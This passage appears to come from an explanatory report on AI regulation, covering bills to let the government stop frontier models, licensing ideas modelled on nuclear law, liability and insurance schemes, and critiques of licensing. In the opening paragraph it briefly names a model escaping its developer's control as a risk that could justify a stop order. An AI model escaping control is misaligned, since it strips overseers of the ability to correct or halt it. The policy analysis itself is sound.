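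Several bills would give the government a power to stop models, but none had become law by the start of December. They differ most in who has to prove what. Under Anthropic's draft, only the Commerce Department could stop a model, and to do so it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or escape from the developer's control. This would put the burden of proof on the government, whereas Teller's committee put it on the designers. It would protect companies from arbitrary orders like the one Anthropic received in June, but a judge might have little evidence about a new model's dangers until something had gone wrong.

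Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, while a Republican remains president. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for mandatory rules on frontier models, but describes their scope and timing as uncertain.

### Borrowing from nuclear law

Proposals to license AI are several years old. In May 2023, Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. That July, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) made a more detailed proposal in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report to regulators, and ways to enforce the standards, possibly including licenses to develop or deploy a frontier model. They gave three reasons for acting early: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to make a released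 model reliably safe, and models can spread quickly.

A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 came closer to the AEC's approach. It would require developers to put their most advanced models through a Department of Energy evaluation program before deploying them. The department has considerable scientific expertise because it inherited the AEC's laboratories. But it also promotes AI research, so, like the AEC, it would oversee a technology it promotes.

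Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argued in June 2023 that licensing could not work for long. The cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling, so licensing would eventually have to cover huge numbers of developers in every country. They also argued that licensing would leave the market to a few companies, and that many products would then share the same weaknesses. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, replied to Anderljung and colleagues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that a general-purpose model is more like a computer than a finished machine. He thought governments should regulate what people do with such models.

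The falling cost of AI is the strongest argument against the nuclear comparison. Enriched uranium did not become something anyone could make at home within a few years of the first power plant. Licensing could still be practical for the newest models, since few companies can afford to train them. The Kill Switch Act, for example, covers only systems that cost more than $100 million to train. But this would restrict access to a capability only until cheaper models caught up.

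Other proposals borrow from the Price-Anderson Act. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes making a frontier developer liable for a catastrophe or near miss without proof of fault. The developer alone would be liable, up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance. Trout expects insurers to study the risks, monitor developers and press for stricter regulation, as the reactor insurers did in 1955.

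The limit brings back the Act's main weakness, because the insurer would pay nothing for harm beyond it. Sharing the cost among companies is also harder in a small industry. The six companies that signed the White House accord would each have to pay $2.5 billion to match the roughly $15 billion that reactor owners can raise together after an accident.

In a companion paper on uninsurable risks, Trout proposes that the government insure AI developers against the largest losses and charge fees based on the risk, which experts would estimate in surveys that reward honest answers. Risk-based fees would improve on the flat fee reactor owners paid in 1957. But honest answers can still be poor estimates, as the spread of the Brookhaven experts' guesses showed.

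The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should use smaller accidents to make developers pay for the larger risks they took. Suppose a release has a one in a million chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, which no company could pay for, and a one in a thousand chance of causing a small accident that the developer could pay for. The average loss from the disaster is $10 million. If a court would add $10 billion in punitive damages after the small accident, the developer faces an average cost of the same amount, which gives it a reason to prevent the disaster.

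Weil's method could apply to an event like the Hugging Face intrusion, in which the direct harm was limited but suggested a larger danger. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for reckless or malicious conduct, so the law would probably have to change. The award also depends on the odds of a disaster. If experts' estimates ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, the right award in this example would range from $10 million to $100 billion.

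AI is also affecting nuclear regulation. In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf argue that governments are using the AI industry's demand for electricity to justify weaker reactor rules. They also criticize plans to speed up licensing by having generative AI draft the safety documents. They object that engineers find hazards by doing the analysis, and that a document nobody had to think through would not show that a reactor was safe.
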